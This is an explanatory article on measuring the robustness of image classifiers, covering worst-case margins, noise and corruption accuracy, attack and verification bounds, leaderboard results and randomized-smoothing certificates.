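# Evaluating Classifier Robustness with Worst-Case Margins, Gaussian-Noise Accuracy and Common-Corruption Curves

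## What robustness means for an image classifier

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Its robustness is the degree to which the label stays correct when the picture changes in a way that should not matter. Interest in robustness comes from two kinds of failure. A network that classifies clean photographs almost perfectly can mislabel one of them after a change too small for a person to notice, if someone designs the change to fool that network. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The same network may also mislabel grainy, blurred or foggy pictures, even though nobody designed those changes to fool it.

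"Robustness" can mean resistance to either kind of failure, which causes confusion. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) observed in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that work on adversarial examples had become so popular that many authors wrote "robustness" when they meant only adversarial robustness.

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), and its test set has 10,000 images. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on its 50,000 validation images.

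### One image and its error set

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers generally divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. Every possible picture of that size is then a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a small change to the picture moves that point a short distance.

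Take a test photograph x whose correct label y is "horse". The classifier assigns a label to every point around x, and some of those labels are wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, call the set of wrongly labelled points the error set, E. Only the part of E near x matters here. It contains the altered versions of this photograph that the classifier labels as something other than a horse, such as a deer or a dog.

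One can ask how near the closest point of E lies. Writing f for the classifier and δ for the change added to the picture, the answer is the worst-case margin, the length of the shortest change that produces an error:

$$d(x,E)=\min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq y\}$$

If the classifier mislabels the clean photograph, the margin is zero. The robust accuracy at a chosen size ε is the share of test images whose margin exceeds ε.

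One can also ask how much of a cloud of random noise falls into E. Gaussian noise adds to each value an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ (sigma). The probability that a noisy copy of x still gets the correct label is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\eta)=y\}\big]$$

where the bold 1 equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. This is the per-image noise accuracy. It measures the share of E in the noise distribution, whatever its distance from x.

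Finally, one can ask whether E contains particular distortions that have names, such as fog, motion blur or JPEG compression. For a single image and a fixed JPEG setting the answer is yes or no, because compression produces one definite picture. Fog is different, since Hendrycks and Dietterich generate a new cloud for each image. Their formula averages over a set C of corruptions and over test images drawn from a distribution D:

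$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

The weights in C should in principle match how often each corruption occurs in the world, but benchmarks give every corruption on a list the same weight. The score therefore depends on which corruptions the benchmark's designers chose to include.

### Worst case and average case

Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption robustness, which is average-case performance under distortions chosen without regard to the classifier, from adversarial robustness, which is worst-case performance under small changes tailored to it. Average-case performance can still be high if the classifier makes a few errors, but in the worst-case measure an image counts as a failure if the classifier mislabels even one point within the permitted distance.

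Their formula for the adversarial case needs some care. They write it as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

with b a small budget. Read literally, the minimum stands outside the probability, so the adversary must find one change δ and add that same change to every picture. The usual definition is harsher. In *RobustBench*, which describes a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) count an image as robustly classified only if the label is correct under every permitted change, so the adversary may pick a different change for each image. Suppose a test set has two images, and that one change breaks the first and another change breaks the second, but no single change breaks both. The literal formula gives 50% and the per-image definition gives 0%. Robust accuracy in the sense used here is the per-image quantity.

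More recent work often calls the average over random changes "probabilistic robustness". In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) define it for one image as the probability that the label stays correct under a random perturbation from a stated distribution, such as Gaussian noise. They consider it arguably more relevant to real applications than worst-case robustness, because many applications only need the risk of error to stay below some threshold. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) also presents the two notions side by side.

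I think that argument is sound only where nobody chooses the perturbation.

When only weather, such as fog, degrades a road camera's images, an error on one image in a million may be acceptable. The same error rate on randomly sampled images offers a content filter little protection, because someone trying to defeat the filter will look for the image it misclassifies.

### Norms and scales

"Near" and "small" have no meaning until one says how to measure length. The two usual measures are norms. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

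$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_n^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

An L-infinity limit therefore applies to each value separately. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains, every pixel may change by up to the limit, and any number of pixels may change. An L2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so an adversary can make a few large changes or many small ones.

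On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues use an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps, and an L2 budget of 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the L2 budget. The L2 budget permits a change of about 127 steps to one value, or a little over two steps to every value.

Gaussian noise vectors are longer still. Each squared noise value averages σ², so the squared length of the whole vector averages nσ², and its typical length is σ√n. With σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, that is about 5.5. In so many dimensions, the length varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so nearly all the noisy copies lie close to the surface of a sphere around the clean image. The lengths below follow from the definitions and ignore the clipping of values below 0 or above 1.

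| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L-infinity length | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| One value changes by half its range | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| Every value rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.54 |
| Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 | about 0.37 | about 5.54 |

The changes in the last two rows have the same L2 length, but one brightens the picture uniformly and the other makes it grainy. Length alone does not determine how hard a picture is for a person or a network to recognise.

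A classifier can have a large margin but low noise accuracy, or a small margin but high noise accuracy. If it labels the horse correctly everywhere within L2 distance 1 and wrongly everywhere beyond, its margin is twice the usual L2 budget. Its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.1 is still practically zero, because the noisy copies lie at a distance of about 5.5. If a classifier's only errors instead fill a tiny region at distance 0.1, its margin is only 0.1, but its noise accuracy is practically 100% because random noise will almost never land in that region. The definitions allow both extremes, though real networks need not resemble either.

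The scales change again on ImageNet, where a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels gives 150,528 values. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) use a classifier's behaviour in noise to derive guarantees against small changes. They note that an L2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Spread evenly over all the values, it would alter each by less than one level. The L-infinity budget that Croce and colleagues set for ImageNet, 4/255, is half the CIFAR-10 budget, but at this image size it allows an L2 length of about 6.1. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of about 39. An L2 radius or noise length is therefore hard to interpret without the dataset and image size.

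### The assumption that the label stays the same

All three formulas compare the classifier's output on the altered picture with y, the label of the original. That comparison makes sense only if an altered picture of a horse still shows a horse. Ford and colleagues state this assumption, and Croce and colleagues say the standard budgets are small enough that the true label should not change.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions of an adversarial example. Each compares the classifier's label for the altered picture with a different label: the classifier's own label for the original ("prediction change"), the true label of the original ("corrupted instance"), or the true label of the altered picture ("error region"). Only the error-region definition guarantees a real mistake, and the paper recommends it. However, it is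 hard to use because perturbed pictures normally have no labels, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out. If no permitted change alters the true label, a condition the 2018 paper calls "truth proximity", the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions coincide. If the classifier also labels the original correctly, all three coincide.

The assumption that small changes preserve a picture's true class does not always hold at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues attacked the test set within that budget and collected the 2,629 pictures that their best network misclassified. Three people and the language model GPT-4 labelled them. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person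 gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object, and in 39% of the invalid pictures the network and most of the human raters chose the same wrong class. Excluding the invalid pictures raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The human evidence is thin, since all three people belonged to the research team. The attack also targeted one unusually robust network, and the same budget might produce fewer invalid pictures against a weaker one. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) adds only an anecdote, in which people at a lecture chose from a short list of classes and agreed with the attack's target label. The evidence is clearer for larger budgets. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020)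 tested hand-made alterations with an L-infinity size of 0.4 on 40 human evaluators. For 88% of the altered pictures, at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a label other than the original one. A network that keeps the original label on such a picture is scored as robust, although people would call it wrong.

Noise and fog present a different difficulty. Heavy fog can hide a horse completely, so that the original label is still true of the scene but no observer could recover it from the picture. An error on such a picture lowers accuracy by the same amount as an error on a picture that anyone can read, although the two are different kinds of error.

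### Accuracy and consistency

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measures accuracy and consistency separately. A classifier is accurate on an altered picture if it gives the true label. It is consistent if it gives the same label as it gave the clean picture, f(x′) = f(x), whether or not that label is right. One can measure consistency without knowing any true labels, which are normally unavailable once a system is in use. But a useless classifier can also score well, since one that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly consistent under any distortion.

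Some published definitions of robustness are based on accuracy and others on consistency. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Shao and colleagues, 2023) defines a classifier as locally robust at a picture if its label stays constant within a given distance of that picture, which is a consistency requirement. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure accuracy on corruptions such as fog, but for a further set of very slight changes they measure consistency by tracking how often the label flips.

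The two measures differ only on pictures that the classifier gets wrong before or after the change. Robust accuracy counts a picture only if the classifier labels the clean version correctly and no change within the budget alters that label, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues, for instance, reaches 93.68% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 73.71% under attack. Accuracy under noise or fog can exceed clean accuracy, because a distortion may push a misclassified picture back to the correct label. Consistency still limits how far accuracy can move from its clean value. If a classifier is right on 90% of clean pictures and keeps its label on 95% of them after a given distortion, its accuracy on the distorted pictures must lie between 85% and 95%.

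## Worst-case margin and robustness curves

The worst-case margin is easy to define and hard to compute. A neural network normally produces a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. Its label for an image x stays correct throughout a neighbourhood of size ε if the correct class y keeps its lead over every other class there. With s_i for the score of class i, the condition is

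$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \min_{i\neq y}\ \big[s_y(x+\delta)-s_i(x+\delta)\big]>0$$

Finding this minimum exactly is NP-hard, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Exact methods, which they call complete verifiers, can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For large networks, researchers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on the margin instead.

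### Upper bounds from search, lower bounds from proof

The upper bound comes from an attack, a program that searches for an error near the image. Most attacks use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel value would affect the network's loss (a number that grows as the network favours wrong classes). Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeatedly changes the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss, moving the result back inside the permitted distance if necessary. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fixed-budget attacks, which look for any error within a stated distance, from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the closest error they can find. Any error an attack finds is real, so the margin is at most the distance to it. But the search can get stuck, so failing to find an error doesn't show that there is none.

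The lower bound comes from a proof that no error exists within some distance. Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest techniques, replaces each pixel value x with the range from x − ε to x + ε and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. The final range for each score is guaranteed to contain every value the score can reach. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, the label cannot change. The ranges are usually too wide because interval arithmetic ignores how quantities vary together. If u lies between −1 and 1, for example, u − u is always 0, but subtracting the two ranges gives anything from −2 to 2. So the network may be robust even when the proof fails. For smoothed classifiers, Cohen and colleagues instead obtain a lower bound from the base classifier's votes on noisy copies of the input.

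Suppose an attack on the horse photograph finds a version at L2 distance 0.9 that the network labels "deer", and a verifier proves that the label stays "horse" everywhere within 0.4. The margin is then between 0.4 and 0.9. The image is robust at a budget of 0.3 and not robust at 1.0, but its robustness at 0.6 is unknown. A count based on the attack scores the image as a success at 0.6, because the attack found no error that close, while a count based on the proof scores it as a failure. A better attack might find an error at 0.7 and a better proof might reach 0.5, which would narrow the range. An error reported at 0.35 would mean that either the proof or the attack program contains a mistake.

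### From one image to a curve

Each image in a test set has one bracket. The following invented test set has five images, and the network mislabels the first even when it is unmodified.

| Image | Proved free of errors up to | Nearest error found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

At ε = 0.6 the attack has broken images 1 and 2, which leaves an accuracy under attack of 60%. The proofs cover only images 4 and 5, so the certified accuracy is 40%. The true robust accuracy is one of those two values, depending on whether image 3 has an error within 0.6. Repeating the count at every ε gives two falling staircases with the true curve between them. For the same network, images and norm, the order cannot change:

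$$\text{certified accuracy}(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}(\varepsilon)$$

An attack can never succeed on an image with a valid certificate, so every certified image also counts as correct under attack.

The gap can be very small. RobustBench lists a five-layer network, trained to be easy to verify, with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, a difference of 40 images in 10,000. However, this network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, usually gives better accuracy both on clean images and under attack, but Melis and colleagues point out that the resulting networks are difficult to verify. The usual evidence for such networks is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

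Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, define the robustness curve in terms of error. It plots, for each ε, the probability that an image has an error within distance ε:

$$r(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{P}\big[\exists\,x' : \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon,\ f(x')\neq y\big]$$

The worst-case error, as a function of ε, is the cumulative distribution of the margins. It starts at the clean error rate, since a mislabelled image has margin zero, and never falls as ε grows. One minus this error gives the robust-accuracy curve. A second curve, the margin curve, replaces f(x′) ≠ y with f(x′) ≠ f(x), so it measures consistency instead of accuracy and starts at zero. At a given ε, the two curves differ only by the fraction of images that the network gives the same wrong label throughout the neighbourhood, so the difference never exceeds the clean error rate and shrinks as ε grows.

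### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Published robustness figures used to depend heavily on which attack each research team chose. AutoAttack removes much of this choice by using a fixed set of four attacks. The set includes white-box attacks, which use the network's gradients, and black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original publications in almost every case re-examined in a large study.

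The RobustBench leaderboard applies AutoAttack to submitted networks at one budget per norm, so each entry is a single point on an upper-bound curve. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimization procedure while classifying, because these features often make gradient-based attacks fail without removing the errors. They acknowledge that some excluded methods, including randomized smoothing, come with real guarantees, so a classifier's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence that it is fragile.

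On 2 April 2026, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues led on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy. On 3 April, the leading network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, had 42.66% robust accuracy at the same budget and 75.22% accuracy on clean images. In May 2026, the table that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software listed 84.97% robust accuracy for the top CIFAR-10 network at an L2 budget of 0.5.

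The ranking uses the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any accepted outside evaluation. This matters for the models at the top of the ranking. MeanSparse is an add-on that suppresses small variations inside an already trained network. The next table shows the RobustBench results for three networks with and without it. The last column comes from gradient attacks that replace the non-smooth part of the network with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

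| Original network | Original, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse improves all three networks and takes first place on both datasets. Under the more suitable attack, all three gains disappear. The best-known figures are lower with MeanSparse by 0.61, 2.13 and 0.41 points, but that is not enough to conclude that it makes networks worse, because nobody knows how far a better attack would lower the figures for the original networks. The improvement measured with AutoAttack came from how it searches for adversarial examples, not from greater robustness.

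### How weak searches inflate robustness

An attack that misses an existing error adds an image to the robust count, so the mistakes of an honest search all push accuracy under attack in the same direction. Croce and colleagues include a small demonstration in their software's instructions. They take 50 CIFAR-10 images and a network that classifies 46 of them correctly. A simple PGD attack leaves 29 correct, or 58%. A stronger gradient attack leaves 27, and a second one with a different loss function breaks one more, for a final figure of 52%. Three images separate the first result from the last, and the network itself never changed. (On the full test set the same network scores 59.53%. With 50 images, the choice of sample alone has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.)

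Larger drops in accuracy occur when a network's design interferes with gradients. On RobustBench, a network that passes on only the strongest signals in each layer keeps 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 7.40% after a longer evaluation that adds 30 restarts of a black-box attack. An adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence, reduced the accuracy of another network with the same feature to 0.16%.

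Cinà and colleagues tested the attacks rather than the classifiers. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ran 102 attacks against nine networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One of the three sources of inconsistency they describe in earlier work is the computing budget. Some attacks restart many times or tune their own settings internally, so attacks given the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of computation. AttackBench counts every forward pass through a network (to compute scores) and every backward pass (to compute gradients), and stops all attacks at the same total. It also keeps the best altered image each attack finds, whereas many attack programs return the image from the last step.

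Implementations of the same attack can also give different results. For each network, Cinà and colleagues combine the results of all attacks into a lower envelope, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each ε. An attack's optimality score depends on the area between its curve and this envelope, and is 100% if the two match everywhere. APGD, a refined form of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Such gaps often come from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. A paper that names only the attack therefore omits implementation details that may matter more than which attack was used.

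The remaining problem is that papers measure an attack's success differently. Some report the share of images it makes the classifier misclassify at a fixed budget ε, and others report the median size of the changes it needs, so the numbers cannot be compared. Even by the first measure, one attack can do better at a small ε and another at a larger one.

The optimality score measures distance from the best known attack, not from the true margin. All the attacks in AttackBench are gradient-based. If a network's gradients cause them all to miss smaller adversarial perturbations, the envelope is too high and each attack scores higher than it should. The score is therefore good evidence that an attack is weak, but much poorer evidence that it is strong enough.

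### Five classifiers at three thresholds

Even with a perfect search, evaluators would still have to choose ε. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single threshold, five gave results for a few, and only five examined a wide range.

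To see whether the choice matters, Risse and colleagues compared five small networks on the CIFAR-10 test set. All had the same design, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, but were trained differently. The first had standard training and the second adversarial training. The third was trained to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case loss ("robust loss"). The fourth combined adversarial training with a term that pushes images away from the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes ("maximum margin"). The fifth used such terms for both the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and the L-infinity norm, to gain robustness in all norms. The researchers report errors, which the table converts to robust accuracy under an L-infinity attack.

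| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Maximum margin, adversarial | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Maximum margin, several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255, while the robust-loss network rises from third to first. The five networks rank in a different order in each column, and papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use thresholds of this size. These rank changes appear as crossings in the full curves that Risse and colleagues drew. The L2 curves for networks trained against L2 attacks also cross several times.

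Some changes of rank in the table are more certain than others. At 8/255 the adversarially trained network trails the several-norms network by one point after rounding. The attack was PGD with a public library's standard settings, and a slightly better attack might well reverse that order. The change of rank between adversarial training and robust loss is far more certain. Adversarial training leads by 5 points at 1/255, but robust loss leads by 11 points at 4/255 and 19 at 8/255. A stronger attack would have to break many more images for the robust-loss network than for the adversarially trained one to undo this, which seems unlikely because the robust-loss network was trained on a provable bound.

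Risse and colleagues also prove that comparing two classifiers at a finite list of thresholds does not, in general, determine how they compare at other thresholds. For any two finite lists with no value in common, they construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower robust error at every threshold on one list and the second has the lower robust error at every threshold on the other. The data lie on a line, and each classifier's boundary is close to the points of a different class. The two groups of points can be spaced independently, so each classifier's robust-error curve can step upward wherever the construction requires.

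Training for one threshold can change the shape of the robustness curve. For the maximum-margin method with adversarial training, the curves on two other image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), change slope at about ε = 0.1, the threshold used in training. Risse and colleagues suggest that the method may have increased images' margins to just above the threshold that the test would check. The change in slope is only a hint of this, but it would not be visible from the accuracy at ε = 0.1 alone.

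Some thresholds are too large for any classifier to meet. In a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the two closest images from different classes are 0.27 apart in the L-infinity norm. The point midway between them is 0.135 from each, and any label a classifier gives it will be wrong for at least one of them. Accuracy and robustness must therefore conflict once the threshold reaches 0.135. Risse and colleagues place the start of this conflict at about 0.27, twice as high. The 0.135 limit is still more than four times the usual threshold of 8/255, or 0.031. For German traffic signs, the smallest distance is 0.07, so the limit is 0.035, barely above 8/255.

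### What changes with the norm

For a linear classifier, which decides by the sign of w·x + b, the effect of the norm is simple. Göpfert and colleagues give the distances to the boundary:

$$d_2=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2},\qquad d_\infty=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_1}$$

With w = (3, 4), dividing the absolute value of any image's score by 5 gives its L2 distance to the decision boundary, and dividing by 7 gives its L-infinity distance. Changing the norm therefore stretches or compresses the curve horizontally by a constant factor but doesn't otherwise change its shape.

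But the constant depends on w, so it differs between classifiers. Suppose there are two data points, (1, 0.7) in one class and (−1, −0.7) in the other. Classifier A uses only the first coordinate, and classifier B uses the sum of both coordinates. In the L2 norm, A's margins are 1 and B's are about 1.2, so B is more robust. In the L-infinity norm, A's margins are still 1 but B's are 0.85, so the ranking reverses. Risse and colleagues give a similar example in which the curves of two linear classifiers cross in the L2 norm but not in the L-infinity norm.

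When the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the shape of the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues use a parabola as the boundary and place all the data at L2 distance 1 from it, so the L2 curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a single threshold. The L-infinity curve climbs in several steps because the points lie in different directions from the boundary.

A change to an input is never larger in the L-infinity norm than in the L2 norm, so robustness at some L-infinity distance implies robustness at the same L2 distance. Göpfert and colleagues infer that demonstrating robustness in the L-infinity norm is enough. This is correct, but the L2 guarantee is weak at the usual budgets for CIFAR-10. An L-infinity margin of 8/255 guarantees an L2 margin of only 0.031, a sixteenth of the standard L2 budget of 0.5.

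In the networks that Risse and colleagues trained, robustness carried over between norms better than this guarantee requires. The maximum-margin network trained with L-infinity adversarial examples had better curves in both norms than its L2-trained counterpart and the network designed for all norms at once. Of the other two, the L2-trained network was more robust at an L-infinity threshold of 2/255 but less robust at an L2 threshold of 0.1, although their curves had similar overall shapes in both norms.

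### Reducing a curve to one number

Leaderboards and abstracts need short summaries, but each of the common ones loses information. For example, two hypothetical networks have known margins on five images. Network P has margins 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and network Q has 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.5.

| Summary | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.45 | 80% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.9 | 0% | 40% |
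| Median margin | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Area under the robust-accuracy curve | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Accuracy at a single threshold records only whether each image's margin is above or below that threshold. At any threshold above 0.44, an image that fails at 0.01 counts the same as one that fails at 0.44. This is the right summary if the threshold comes from a real limit on what an attacker can do, but otherwise it is arbitrary.

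The median margin is the distance at which half the images have failed. It requires no chosen threshold and can still be computed when an attack finds no error for a few images. But it does not show how small the margins in the lower half are or how large those in the upper half are. If clean accuracy is below 50%, the median is zero regardless of the margins of the correctly classified images. The verifiable network with 44.73% clean accuracy therefore has a median margin of zero, even though about 32% of all test images are provably robust at 8/255.

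The area under the whole robust-accuracy curve equals the average margin, with a margin of zero for every mislabelled image:

$$\int_0^\infty \mathbb{P}[d(x,E)>\varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}[d(x,E)]$$

The area under the curve uses every image but doesn't show how the margins are distributed, so a few very large margins can compensate for many tiny ones, as they do for network Q. Stopping the curve at a maximum ε limits this effect, but the maximum is another arbitrary choice.

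The area also combines robustness with clean accuracy, because it equals clean accuracy multiplied by the average margin of the correctly labelled images. Cinà and colleagues therefore warn against comparing areas between networks with different clean accuracies. A network with 95% clean accuracy and an average margin of 0.40 on the images it labels correctly has an area of 0.38, while one with 80% clean accuracy and an average margin of 0.45 has an area of 0.36. Dividing each area by clean accuracy puts the second network ahead, but the two averages then cover different images. The second network may have the larger average because it mislabels more of the hard images even without an attack, which excludes them from its average. Comparing margins on the images that both networks label correctly avoids this problem, provided the report also gives both clean accuracies.

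## Certified-radius curves from randomized smoothing

Methods such as interval bound propagation prove robustness by working through a network layer by layer. According to Cohen and colleagues, as of 2019 no such method had worked on a network large enough to classify ImageNet. Randomized smoothing doesn't analyze the layers. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an image, counts the labels and derives a guarantee from the counts. This works for any classifier, however large, but the guarantee applies to a new classifier, which predicts the label the original gives most often under noise.

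Call the original network f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}_{\eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big]$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling.

### From votes to a radius

For the horse photograph, the procedure runs as follows.

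1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, run the base classifier on each, and pick the most frequent label, here "horse".
2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many the base classifier labels "horse".
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on p_A, the probability that a noisy copy gets the label "horse". The bound holds with confidence 1 − α, and α is normally 0.001.
4. If the bound is not above one half, abstain.
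5. Otherwise return the label "horse" and a certified radius R.

Writing an underlined p_A for the lower bound, the radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard bell curve. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 at a probability of one half and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

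The first 100 copies serve only to choose a label. If the same votes were also used to measure that label's share, the estimate would tend to be too high, because a label that happened to do well in that sample would be more likely to be chosen.

A lower bound of 0.9 requires about 90,300 votes out of 100,000, rather than 90,000, because the bound allows for chance. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the radius is 1.28σ. A bound of 0.99 gives 2.33σ. The table converts these multiples into L2 distances at the three noise levels that most papers use.

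| Lower bound on p_A | Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 0.77 | 1.55 | 3.09 |
| 0.99993 (all 100,000 votes agree) | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

No image can do better than the last row. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the true p_A might be slightly below 1. The lower bound is the value of p_A at which a unanimous vote would happen with probability α, which is α^(1/n) for n samples:

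$$\underline{p_A}=0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx 0.99993,\qquad R\approx 3.8\,\sigma$$

More sampling raises the cap on the certified radius slowly, from about 1.5σ with 100 samples to 2.5σ with 1,000, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 4.3σ with a million. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of samples. With 100,000 samples, certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would have taken about two months on one graphics card. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of them.

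The rule about one half is a simplification. The full theorem also uses p_B, the probability of the second most frequent label:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The procedure assumes the least favourable case, in which every vote not cast for "horse" goes to a single rival, so that p_B = 1 − p_A. If "horse" gets 40% of the votes and six other labels get 10% each, the smoothed classifier returns "horse" and the full formula would give a radius of about 0.51σ, but the procedure abstains. Cohen and colleagues accept such abstentions because they found that the remaining votes more often go to one rival than spread evenly over many.

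### A guarantee for the smoothed classifier

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f, and g can have a positive certified radius at an input that f misclassifies. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which the input is a single number. The image is at 0, its correct label is "horse" and σ is 1. The base classifier outputs "deer" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "horse" everywhere else. It misclassifies the image itself, so its worst-case margin is zero. But about 54% of noisy copies land outside the interval, so the smoothed classifier outputs "horse", with a certified radius of Φ⁻¹(0.54), or 0.1.

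The smoothed classifier is far more robust than that. Shifting the image in either direction moves more of the noise out of the "deer" interval, so the output is "horse" everywhere and the true margin is infinite. A certified radius is only a lower bound on the true margin, and here it is a very loose one. Still, no formula that uses only the vote shares can improve on it. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares would make the smoothed label flip. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires knowing something about the base classifier besides its vote shares.

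For the same reason, the certified curve of a smoothed classifier does not measure the robust accuracy of its base network, and an attack on the base network does not give an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy. The guarantee applies only if the deployed system uses the smoothed classifier's voting procedure.

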